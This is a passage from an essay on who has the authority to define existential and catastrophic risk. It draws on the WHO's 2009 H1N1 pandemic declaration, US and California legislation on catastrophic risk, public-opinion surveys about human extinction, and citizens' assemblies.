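Cremer and Kemp warn that the assumptions behind the techno-utopian approach "might be particularly vulnerable to securitisation and misuse". Almost any present sacrifice can look small compared with the loss of every future generation, and they worry that governments could use the prospect of an existential catastrophe to justify dangerous exceptional measures, including emergency powers that officials abuse or refuse to give up.

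In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asked what could prevent mass destruction if a technology let almost anyone cause it. One extreme possibility he considered was a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and authorities step in when they detect a suspicious act. He recognized that such a system could be abused, and he did not propose building it now. But an official who wanted the system could cite his argument without his reservations.

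The choice of definition complicates the critics' case. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so anyone using them to assess a worldwide surveillance system has to consider the chance that it will produce one. Critics find the extinction-only definition easier to accept, but it doesn't count that danger as an existential risk. An official using it could still object to tyranny on other grounds, but would have to weigh it against a risk that sounds graver.

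In a 2023 *Global Policy* article, "Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?", Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry are concerned with who would gain power by providing "existential security", Ord's phrase for what sounds like something everyone should want. Humanity has no government or army, so the strongest states and institutions would probably act in its name.

Abusing power in the name of protecting humanity could be worse than abusing it in the name of national security. Someone whose country abuses emergency powers can sometimes flee abroad or appeal to another government, but nobody could flee from a worldwide system. Dissenters might also find it hard to challenge officials who claimed to be protecting all of humanity, including people not yet born.

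Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde give some reason to doubt that this will happen soon. They observed that speakers had generally been more successful at securitizing states and nations than humanity as a whole, because people identify more strongly with a limited group. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments mentioned existential risks but created no emergency powers. A more likely danger is that a government will treat a global threat as a matter of national security and use the powers it already has. It might keep research secret, for example, or race to build a dangerous technology before a rival does.

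Defenders of the scholars can accept all these warnings and still deny that the scholars needed permission to define existential risk. Earle, who died in 1954, hardly needed the consent of Canadian steelworkers in 1940 because a president might one day use "national security" against them. Governments feared that "human security" would be used to justify invasions, but that did not make it wrong for UNDP to publish the idea. If possible misuse took away the right to propose a concept, nobody could propose "public health" or "democracy", since governments have abused people in the name of both.

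This reply is convincing on the question of authority, but scholars have other duties. Anyone who can foresee a particular misuse should warn against it, especially when advising a government. Bostrom gave such a warning when he discussed surveillance. A scholar could go further and state that calling something an existential risk never by itself justifies suspending elections or censoring critics. Readers would then know when an official had gone beyond the scholar's argument.

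Public approval doesn't reliably prevent misuse either, since officials broadened the meaning of "national security" after Congress had approved the institutions responsible for it. Scholars can define existential risk in a way that rules out the use of force, as the General Assembly did for "human security", but they can't make a government observe that limit.

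## Does a definition need approval once official decisions depend on it?

On 11 June 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared H1N1 swine flu a pandemic. Governments had written emergency plans and signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO used that word, so their decisions depended on how it was defined. No parliament or assembly of states had approved the definition, and critics soon accused WHO officials of changing it to fit the virus.

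### How did swine flu become a pandemic?

In 2003, the WHO told governments that a pandemic occurs when a new influenza virus appears to which people have no immunity, causing several epidemics at once around the world "with enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May 2009, weeks after doctors had detected H1N1, the WHO removed the part about simultaneous epidemics, deaths and illnesses. A WHO communications officer told a journalist that the correct definition was outbreaks in at least two of the WHO's world regions. H1N1 was new and had crossed continents, so it met that definition. Nobody yet knew how deadly it was, and it turned out to be mild for most people.

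In *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, the philosopher Monte Cairns tried to establish who had made the decision. The WHO's 194 member states send delegates to the World Health Assembly, which met that May. Their discussion of pandemics covered only the sharing of virus samples and access to vaccines and other benefits. The Director-General made the declaration with advice from an emergency committee of 15 experts she had selected. The committee met in private, so outsiders can't tell whose values influenced the result.

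The WHO couldn't order any government to act. International rules required each country to keep an emergency plan, and the pandemic declaration was in effect a strong recommendation to use it. But Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Lashes Out As Council Of Europe Preps Hearing On Flu Pandemic* (2010) reported that the declaration also automatically triggered measures such as vaccine production contracts. A ministry that signs such a contract lets another organization decide when it has to pay. It could keep that decision by writing its own condition into the contract, such as a minimum death rate among people infected.

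### A definition or a description?

In early 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, took up a motion about the declaration. Its supporters worried that drug companies had influenced health agencies in order to sell vaccines. The WHO called allegations of a fake pandemic "wrong and irresponsible". A later independent review, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, found no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions.

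The complaint about the definition was harder to dismiss. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the British politician Flynn (2010) objected that the WHO could now declare a pandemic without showing that it was likely to be severe. *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the resolution the Assembly adopted based on his report, criticized distorted health priorities and wasted public money. The Assembly's *Recommendation 1929 (2010)* added that a lack of transparency in public decisions "undermines democratic principles".

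The WHO answered that it had changed a description of pandemics, never the definition, and admitted that "confusing descriptions and definitions" was its own fault. The distinction is real. If a guidebook describes birds as animals that fly and the publisher deletes that remark, penguins don't become birds, because they already were. The WHO's formal scale of pandemic phases, from 2005, did depend on how a virus spread, not on how many people it killed. A warning issued only after enormous numbers of deaths would also come too late to be much use.

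Still, "a pandemic occurs when" is how people usually begin a definition, and governments had planned for a deadly virus. If the WHO knew that its formal test ignored severity, it should have told them before they signed contracts.

Cairns accepts the Council of Europe's account that the WHO redefined "pandemic", and he thinks it makes little difference whether we call the change a redefinition or a redescription. But the distinction affects how serious the charge against the WHO is, because correcting a misleading description is less serious than changing which outbreaks count as pandemics. Cairns also writes that H1N1 could not have counted as a pandemic under the 2003 wording, but the word "enormous" in that wording sets no specific threshold. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that H1N1 killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its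 first year, a large toll but one similar to that of ordinary seasonal influenza. His philosophical argument holds despite these doubts, because it needs only a case in which officials could change a definition while deciding whether something fits it.

### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose that, under the WHO's settled definition, a new virus causes a pandemic if it spreads to two regions and kills at least one in a thousand of the people it infects (these numbers are invented). A new virus has reached two regions, and early data suggest a 20 percent chance that it is that deadly. Officials risk raising a false alarm if they declare a pandemic and missing a real one if they wait.

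If missing a pandemic would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should declare one once its probability exceeds about 9 percent (1 in 11). If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk. Values affect how much evidence officials should demand, but better data would reduce the danger.

Better data wouldn't show whether the definition should require one death in a thousand infections, one in a hundred, or no minimum death rate. A strict definition could delay help while a dangerous virus spreads, and a loose one could close schools and use up public budgets over a mild illness. These are ontic risks, because they come from where the definition sets the threshold.

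The choice of definition also affects forecasts. *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* (2021) examines how different definitions change estimates of pandemic risk early in an outbreak. One definition, from a dictionary of epidemiology, refers to crossing international boundaries. An outbreak that spread 500 kilometres through the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg would cross international borders, while one that spread as far within Brazil might cross none, even if it infected as many people.

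Cairns thinks WHO officials handled inductive risk reasonably in 2009. They didn't know how deadly H1N1 was, and they judged that doing too much would be safer than doing too little. He objects that they then let this judgment determine the definition, which made it true that H1N1 was a pandemic. Values can justify acting on weak evidence, but wanting governments to use their emergency plans is not evidence about a virus. Officials could have said that H1N1 did not fit the description governments had planned for, and then recommended using parts of the plans anyway.

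### Should the public write the definition and leave the verdict to experts?

Cairns compares definitions with laws, and the classification of a virus with a jury's verdict. A broader legal definition of slander protects more reputations but restricts more speech. Elected legislators should make that choice in public. A jury then decides whether the evidence shows that a particular defendant committed slander. We don't want jurors to follow opinion polls, and we certainly don't want them to rewrite the law to fit the verdict they prefer. The public still has some control over the verdict, because its representatives have limited what a jury can call slander.

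Cairns concludes that science needs only partial democratization. If the public or its representatives chose the definition of "pandemic", experts could judge the evidence about each virus without further approval. In the H1N1 case, this would reduce the number of judgments needing public input from two to one. It would save more work over time, since officials apply a definition much more often than they change it. Other philosophers, including Andrew Schroeder and Zeynep Pamuk, have proposed ways to find out what the public wants, but Cairns is mainly concerned with which judgments require public input.

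Cairns's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the view held by Bostrom's defenders, who treat proposing a concept as harmless and demand approval only for policy. In Cairns's example, the choice of concept most needs approval, because it limits everything the experts can do afterwards. But he is discussing categories that already have official consequences, so his argument applies to the official who writes a definition into a programme's rules, and much less to the philosopher who proposed it.

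The legal comparison is also imperfect, because judges developed much of the law of slander in England and the United States, and legislators later amended parts of it. That process is closer to letting experts propose a definition that elected representatives can overrule than to requiring legislators to write it from the start.

The law also sets how sure juries must be. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases a claim need only be more likely true than false. In the invented example, the definition stays the same, but officials would declare a pandemic at a 20 percent chance under one view of the consequences and wait under the other. The public could therefore have good reason to influence the general standard of evidence too, even if it left decisions about each outbreak to experts.

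Legislators can leave a definition loose on purpose. Cairns takes an example from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. US disability benefits were meant for people whose medical condition made them unable to work. That left out people who could do some work but whose condition gave them no realistic chance of being hired. Congress told officials to avoid turning disability into unemployment, but to be "realistic" about it. Elected representatives thus gave officials room to treat unusual cases fairly.

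### Why keep a definition stable?

If a definition changes after a government has written a plan based on it, the government may end up using the plan for a different kind of event. Cairns thinks something like this happened with H1N1. People also find it harder to trust experts who seem to change the criteria after seeing whether an event meets them, and suspicions about the 2009 declaration later resurfaced in conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

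But a stable definition can still be bad. If doctors had discovered in 2009 that the old wording excluded a virus that rarely killed but left millions of people disabled, keeping it would have protected the governments' plans but failed the patients. A reasonable compromise is to revise definitions between emergencies, give notice, and apply the new version only to later cases. During an emergency, officials can recommend action against a danger that doesn't meet the definition without claiming that it does.

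Governments have since done something close to what Cairns wanted. The international health rules in force in 2009 did not define "pandemic". In June 2024, the World Health Assembly adopted amendments that define a "pandemic emergency" by four conditions: wide spread across countries, health systems that cannot cope, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for coordinated international action. The amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. The Director-General still decides whether an outbreak qualifies.

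The Director-General also keeps wide discretion, because a high risk that a disease will spread widely, overwhelm hospitals and cause disruption is enough to meet the definition. One Director-General might call a 10 percent chance high, while another might wait for 40 percent. Every country has an equal vote in the Assembly, but Cairns notes that weaker states may be unwilling to oppose their creditors or trading partners.

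### Can officials make value judgments without public approval?

The philosopher Hannah Hilligardt argues in *Science as Public Service* that a judgment can be legitimate in a democracy even if the public never endorsed it. She compares publicly funded scientists and regulators with civil servants, who have to interpret vague instructions and balance conflicting aims because ministers can't settle every detail in advance. She judges legitimacy by whether the institution as a whole has a proper role in the democratic system, performs that role well, and faces suitable limits on its power.

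Hilligardt limits the values officials may impose by drawing on the philosopher Joseph Heath, who expects civil servants to uphold efficiency, equality and liberty, but only in a minimal sense that people with different politics can accept. Officials may act against clear injustice without waiting for a vote, but they should generally defer to elected politicians when principles conflict in complicated ways.

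Hilligardt gives the example of international climate reports. If the writers accept only evidence that meets a fixed, high standard, they may miss serious harm in poor regions where few researchers have collected data. Relaxing the standard is a value judgment, but Hilligardt thinks the writers may be justified in making it, even without public approval, if the strict standard would endanger the basic rights of people in those regions.

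Cairns finds this persuasive but thinks Hilligardt overlooks that a jury's legitimacy comes partly from legislators having already defined the offence. The two positions are fairly compatible, because officials with a mandate can make many judgments without consulting the public, as Hilligardt says, and a publicly chosen definition can set the limits of that mandate, as Cairns wants. They are harder to reconcile when an agency writes the definition that its own powers depend on. Hilligardt could defend such an agency if people had effective ways to challenge it, but the WHO's private deliberations in 2009 made such challenges difficult.

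On Hilligardt's view, a public health agency could probably adopt the extinction-only definition of existential risk without a special vote, since protecting everyone's life is a very minimal principle. It could not adopt Bostrom's typology so easily, because people with different politics disagree about whether humanity must reach technological maturity. But she admits that the line between shared principles and political disputes is "both unstable and contested". She also excludes commercial research from her argument, which would be hard to extend to a private foundation because the public never gave the foundation its role.

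### How did Congress define existential risk?

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which is now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". That definition doesn't mention humanity's potential. The Act separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

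The extinction-only wording dates from the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), in which four senators defined existential risk in June as "the risk of human extinction". An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2022) in July used the same words.

Legislators changed another definition much more. The June bill had a combined category, "global catastrophic and existential threats", for dangers that could cause human extinction or do great harm to civilization worldwide. The final Act removed extinction and the global scale from the definition, which now covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to human civilization. In US law, critical infrastructure means systems vital to the United States, so a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid might count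 as a "global catastrophic and existential" threat even if the rest of the world was unharmed.

The Act's practical effects are modest. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks and report to Congress every ten years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the first assessment at the research organization RAND and covered both extinction and lesser global catastrophes. This resembles Cairns's division of labour, in which legislators set the categories and experts judge the evidence. The narrow definition of existential risk excludes less than it might seem to, because a danger that falls short of extinction can still receive attention as a global catastrophic risk.

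### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's legislators set a very different threshold for catastrophe in SB 53, a law on the largest AI models that the governor signed in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

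- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both serious harm and one of these three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the deaths and damage beside the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough, but a model that escaped control without threatening serious harm would not meet the definition. The law also excludes some causes of harm, including lawful activity by the federal government.

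The table applies the federal and Californian definitions to five outcomes.

| Outcome | US Act: existential risk | US Act: global catastrophic risk | California: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a covered AI model gave expert-level help |
| A permanent world dictatorship | No | Probably | Only if a listed kind of incident helped cause it |
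| A permanent technological plateau | No | Doubtful | No |
| A chemical attack kills 60 people with a covered AI model's expert help | No | No | Yes |
| A covered AI model's bad medical advice kills 1,000 people in separate incidents | No | No | No |

Researchers usually set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 10 percent of humanity, about 16 million times California's threshold of 50 people. The difference doesn't make either figure wrong, because a state government has good reason to prevent an attack that kills 60 of its residents, even though the attack would hardly endanger humanity.

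California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, as the state defines them, and violations can bring fines of up to $1 million. But each developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose such a risk. In Cairns's terms, the legislators defined the offence but let the potential defendant help decide how much evidence is enough. That is a strong reason to require outside scrutiny, but the law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

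Every year, starting by January 2027, state officials will review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, with input from academics, industry and others. The law doesn't require them to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Legislators removed that power and had officials recommend changes to the legislature instead, which keeps the decision with people whom voters can remove.

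New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. The version the legislature had passed that June set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Did legislators correct the experts?

The federal Act's definition covers only human extinction, while Bostrom's also covers the loss of humanity's long-term potential. The Act's successive texts show that legislators kept the narrow definition, but not that they considered a broader one and rejected it, so they don't establish that Congress was making a democratic correction to Bostrom. The narrow definition was already available from experts, including Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who had discussed it in 2015. The Act's examples of threats, such as nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, also closely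 match the field's usual list, and Sundaram and Mani found the criteria for choosing them unclear.

Experts were also involved in the legislation. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, supported an interagency task force in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. It used "existential threats" loosely, to include pandemics and climate change in general. The senators wanted their June bill to have the President consult regularly with outside specialists on these risks.

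The clause on critical infrastructure is the best evidence that Congress acted independently of researchers on existential risk. It made it easier to count damage to American infrastructure as a global threat, which moved the combined category away from humanity as a whole and towards the ordinary concerns of homeland security. The researchers would have had little reason to suggest that change. Bostrom's critics had wanted a wider public to decide which futures matter, and the clause did not address that demand, even if it was a correction of some other kind.

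The vote is weak evidence that members of Congress endorsed any of these definitions. They passed the Act as part of the huge annual defence authorization bill, and a member could have voted for that bill because of military pay without reading the definition of "existential risk". Congress still had the authority to adopt the definition for American agencies, though not on behalf of humanity.

California legislators adjusted the threshold itself. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described a bill that defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gave the number as 50. After opponents objected, legislators narrowed other parts of the bill, for instance by leaving out a plan for independent audits. They made these changes before any company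 had to rely on the definition, whereas the WHO changed its wording while H1N1 was already spreading.

Experts had influenced that bill too. The governor had vetoed a stricter one in 2024 and then convened a working group, and SB 53 was meant to put the group's report into effect. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic, an AI company that the law would regulate, supported it. This influence doesn't make the result undemocratic, because legislators always depend on other people for ideas. They can still make a real choice if they know the alternatives and can change the wording, as California's legislators did when they cut the number from 100 to 50.

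## How could the public authorize a definition of a risk to all humanity?

The US Congress and California's legislature could each adopt a definition because they answer to voters, but humanity as a whole has no legislature. The nearest substitute is the UN General Assembly, where unelected governments vote alongside elected ones. Getting all of humanity to approve a definition of existential risk would require another procedure, and philosophers designed the most detailed proposals for much smaller groups.

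### Three ways to settle a value-laden term

In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) describe three options for researchers who use a thick concept such as wellbeing. First, they can make it a technical term. Newton's "mass" doesn't have to match what people ordinarily mean by the word, and a psychologist could similarly stipulate that "wellbeing" means a score on a questionnaire. Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising is a defence of this approach. Second, researchers can make the value judgment themselves and argue for it, like the psychologists who wrote that a good society is one that makes its citizens happy. Third, they can settle the meaning through a legitimate political process, which takes into account the values of the people the research may affect.

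Alexandrova and Fabian accept a definition without a political process in two cases. They let researchers use a technical term in highly theoretical work, and rely on their own judgment if the result would be the same under any reasonable definition. They think neither approach is enough when the research is close to policy. For example, economists in Britain found that mental illness was the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. If a government then makes therapy a condition of unemployment benefits, claimants have to live with a conception of wellbeing that nobody asked them about.

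By this standard, Greaves can test definitions of existential catastrophe in a philosophy paper without consulting anyone. Astronomers can also look for large asteroids without consulting anyone, since human extinction is at least a candidate for prevention under every definition. But an adviser who ranks early detection of pathogens against support for technological progress does need to consult others, because the ranking depends on the definition.

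Defenders of life satisfaction surveys call them democratic because respondents judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian object that nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction was a fair measure of wellbeing. Ord's definition has a similar weakness. Readers can interpret "potential" according to their own values, but they had no say in whether potential is what should be protected.

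### How people in financial hardship helped define "thriving"

Alexandrova and Fabian tried the political option with Turn2us, a British charity that gives emergency grants and helps people claim benefits. The charity wanted to know whether its work helped people thrive, so it had to define thriving for people short of money. They used coproduction, in which researchers share power over a definition with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Clients know what hardship is like, staff know which questions are practical to ask, and academics know the theories and the statistics.

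The work went as follows:

1. The charity sent a survey to its newsletter readers, and 1,550 users of its services replied. It asked what thriving meant to them and what others misunderstood about people in their circumstances.
2. A working group gave equal representation to people with experience of financial insecurity, charity staff and academics. Each member interviewed at least one person from each of the other two backgrounds, making 23 interviews in all.
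3. The academics sorted the interviews into themes, and the whole group debated them until it agreed on a preliminary theory.
4. The charity's board commented. Twelve more people with experience of hardship then joined a workshop to examine the theory, and most of their suggestions concerned its language.
5. The organizers revised the report, got the workshop's approval, and put it to newsletter readers in a second survey for endorsement.

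The charity's coproduction lead chaired the meetings under a written agreement meant to stop anyone from dominating. The project paid the participants the equivalent of the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors.

The group agreed on an account of thriving under financial insecurity and produced some possible questions, but no fully validated scale. The charity had already found academic measures unsuitable because one kind of survey was too long for somebody desperate for help, and another hardly detected the changes the charity's help made.

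The clients had more power than the people who testified at Brundtland's hearings, because the working group needed their agreement. But the people who endorsed the result were self-selected newsletter readers. Twelve newcomers mainly suggested changes of wording, perhaps because the group had got the substance right, or perhaps because they were reluctant to reopen a theory that everyone else had accepted.

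Alexandrova and Fabian concede that the method may not suit national or international measures, where the population is larger and more varied. Existential risk adds another difficulty because nobody has experienced human extinction. But many people have lived through famine, civil war, dictatorship or the destruction of their community. They may understand better than a philosopher what makes a collapse unrecoverable, so they could be valuable members of a working group on that part of the definition.

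### Could scholars look up the majority's values?

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder proposes, in Cairns's summary, that scientists who have to make a value judgment should use the informed values of the public and policymakers, and prefer the more common ones if they can't accommodate everybody. Schroeder thinks researchers often have enough data about those values already, so they needn't hold a meeting each time. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge 2025) reports that he applied the idea to measures of quality of life, arguing that they should be egalitarian because most citizens hold egalitarian views about health. He makes an exception for explicitly anti-democratic values such as racism.

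A scholar who wanted to define existential risk this way would need to know what most people think humanity must not lose. Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether people think extinction is far worse than a catastrophe humanity survives.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's thought experiment about nuclear war. They randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. One group of 257 people ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and those who did then said whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the gap between the second and third regarded extinction as uniquely bad. The other four groups answered the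 same questions about altered versions of the scenario, and the researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans.

| What participants read | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, United States |
|---|---|---|
| The basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| The basic version, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
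| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long-term future unless someone mentions it. They also tested 71 people recruited through effective altruism and existential risk groups, all of whom considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who read the basic version and gave the usual ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

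Cremer and Kemp claim that the field's values are unusual, and this study, which they cite, supports that claim more directly than their figures on philosophers and transhumanists do. But the gap between the field and the public is much smaller when people expect a wonderful future, so the two groups may disagree partly about what the future will be like. The researchers warned that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views. The answers about a wonderful future are no better as a guide to policy, because no scientist can promise a world without war, crime or sadness.

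More recent surveys show how much people's answers depend on the question asked. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 69 percent of 185 Americans and 70 percent of 143 Chinese participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the others thought it neither good nor bad. Of the Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

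The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 percent in the American sample and 15 percent in the Chinese one. Participants thought it would have to be much more likely to become the top priority, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked people about a threat to a single city of a million, which lowered the median threshold from 20 to 9.5 percent. But the participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than before.

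Schroeder's scholar would therefore have to decide which answers express the public's informed values. A supporter of Bostrom might choose the answers to the version with the wonderful future, a critic might choose the answers to the basic version, and both could say they were following the majority.

Even a perfectly accurate survey wouldn't authorize a definition. The participants in these studies answered questions that psychologists had written. Nobody offered them a choice between definitions, let them propose amendments, or told them that their answers would count as approval. Similarly, a candidate has to win an election to take office, even if an opinion poll predicted the result exactly.

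Statisticians have come closer to authorization by telling people how their answers will be used. Britain's Office for National Statistics asked citizens "What matters to you?" and considered the answers when choosing between measures of wellbeing. Ohnesorge notes that Alexandrova defended this exercise in 2018. The office still made the decision, so this was an unusually direct consultation rather than an authorization.

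### Would a citizen jury do better?

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk wants citizens to hear the arguments before they give their opinions. In her "science courts", as Cairns describes them, experts argue for rival answers before a jury made up of a representative sample of citizens. The jurors question the experts, deliberate, and say which outcome they prefer. Pamuk has the experts argue against one another because laypeople would find it hard to challenge a united panel.

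In a court on existential risk, one philosopher might defend the extinction-only definition and another Bostrom's typology. A third witness could argue that the law doesn't need the category of existential risk because "global catastrophic risk" is enough. The jurors could ask questions that a survey leaves out, such as whether and why a billion fair but technologically static years would be a catastrophe.

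Schroeder and Pamuk disagree about what makes a decision democratic. Under Schroeder's approach, WHO officials could have chosen a legitimate definition of "pandemic" in private by following the majority's values. Pamuk's approach rules that out because it treats public argument as the source of legitimacy.

Cairns sees problems with both following the majority and deliberating. Officials who follow the majority will tend to neglect minorities, who may then also lose the support of scientific findings when they argue for their own priorities. Deliberation can suffer from existing inequalities, such as those between strong and weak states if the World Health Assembly acted as Pamuk's jury. Randomly chosen citizens are less beholden to foreign creditors than diplomats are, but they too bring shared assumptions. If everyone assumes that technological progress is the measure of a civilization,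 nobody may think to question it.

The organizers also have to choose the witnesses. If all of them came from the existential risk field, the jurors could compare Bostrom's wording with Ord's, but might never hear the argument that "potential" is the wrong thing to protect. A court therefore needs at least one witness who rejects the field's whole approach.

Science courts are expensive, and Pamuk expects each important and uncertain decision to need its own. Holding one for every estimate of pandemic risk would be unworkable, but holding one for a definition is affordable because officials might revisit it only once in ten years.

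### Has anyone tried this on a global scale?

Between 17 January and 14 March 2026, 105 people from about sixty countries and territories discussed food and climate change in fourteen three-hour online sessions, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. Organizers chose them by lottery to reflect the world's regions, ages and genders, slightly favoring the global South and places more vulnerable to climate change. The members heard from scientists and from one another, and some farmed or fished for a living.

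Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that the assembly's members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 percent support. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions. Rich Wilson, who wrote the article and works for the foundation behind the assembly, says nobody engineered the shift. He may be right, but organizers choose what an assembly's members hear, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing than his assurance.

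The organizers also chose the question. According to Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, they asked what changes, "if any", people should make to food so that everyone has enough while humanity tackles climate change. The question already contained both aims. Someone would also have to word the question for an assembly on existential risk. Members might list disasters if asked "Which events could kill everyone?" but start by deciding what matters if asked "What must humanity never lose?"

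Each of the 105 members stands for about 78 million people. With that many members, an assembly can show that ordinary people from very different countries can work through a hard subject together, but it can't reliably represent smaller groups. In a purely random draw, a people who make up 1 percent of humanity would have no member about a third of the time.

The assembly's conclusions do not bind any government. The organizers hope to feed them into the UN climate process, so this was a consultation by the standards used for definitions. An assembly can lead to more than consultation if another body has agreed to act on the result. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. No one can call a world referendum, but the UN General Assembly could promise to vote on whatever definition a citizens'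 assembly proposes.

Organizers of an earlier Global Assembly wrote that the public sees such recommendations as highly legitimate because they come from a representative sample rather than from politicians. If so, people would be more likely to accept an assembly's definition. But people can also trust an unfair procedure, so their trust doesn't show that the assembly had the right to decide.

The 2026 assembly dealt with climate change, which is one of the field's usual dangers because it can cause a catastrophe, but nobody asked the members to define a risk. Other assemblies have discussed artificial intelligence. In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva brought together 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland, who made 20 proposals about AI in general, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

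The Odyssean Institute designed its procedure specifically for existential and catastrophic risks. It began its first trial with exercises in which experts tried to foresee risks from AI, and scheduled a national citizens' assembly in Britain to conclude in November 2026. *The Odyssean Process* proposes that 100 citizens identify their values, possible solutions and the main uncertainties, then help develop plans that would meet several of their aims. Citizens who have identified their values could then say what would count as an existential catastrophe, though the institute's purpose is to improve policy.

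### Do democracies judge better?

Cremer and Kemp think that democratic procedures would make the field more accurate as well as fairer. They rely on Landemore, who argues that an inclusive democracy can be expected to make better decisions than a few wise people. She builds on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about groups of problem-solvers.

In Hong and Page's model, each person starts from the best answer so far and improves it until she gets stuck. Suppose the best possible answer is worth 100, and three experts with the same training all get stuck at 80, even when they work together. A more varied group could reach 100 even if none of its members would have reached 80 alone. One member gets as far as 60, another knows how to get from 60 to 85, and a third knows how to get from 85 to 100. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a random group drawn from a varied population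 will almost certainly outperform a group of the best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's result follows almost entirely from its conditions. The theorem assumes that whenever the group is stuck on an imperfect answer, somebody in the population can improve it. It also draws on so large a population that the "best individuals" are in effect copies of one another. A group that can always improve its answer will beat copies of one person who sometimes can't. Real experts differ from one another, and everyone in a real crowd can be stuck on the same mistake, so we can learn little from the theorem about whether an assembly would judge better than a university department.

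Even if Thompson were wrong, the theorem would be of limited use for choosing a definition, because it assumes that everyone agrees on which answers are better. This assumption roughly holds when people want to know how likely a volcanic eruption is to cause famine, and a varied team may notice something about grain stores or trade that the volcanologists missed. But if one person thinks a permanent technological plateau is a disaster and another thinks it is a pleasant way to live, they have no shared scale on which the group could improve its answer.

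Cremer and Kemp also argue that democracy is a safeguard. They note that democracies avoid famines and go to war less often, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. They think it extremely unlikely that ordinary citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of an intergalactic future. This is a good argument for public control over policy, but it doesn't show that the public must also approve the definition, since voters could reject such a sacrifice whatever definition researchers used.

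Their remaining argument is that everyone has a claim to a say in humanity's future. This argument doesn't require the public to be good at forecasting, and it applies directly to the choice of what to protect, so it is the strongest of their three arguments when applied to a definition.

### Could public involvement make the science worse?

Ohnesorge argues that researchers sometimes have to ignore what the public values in order to measure anything properly. His example is earthquakes.

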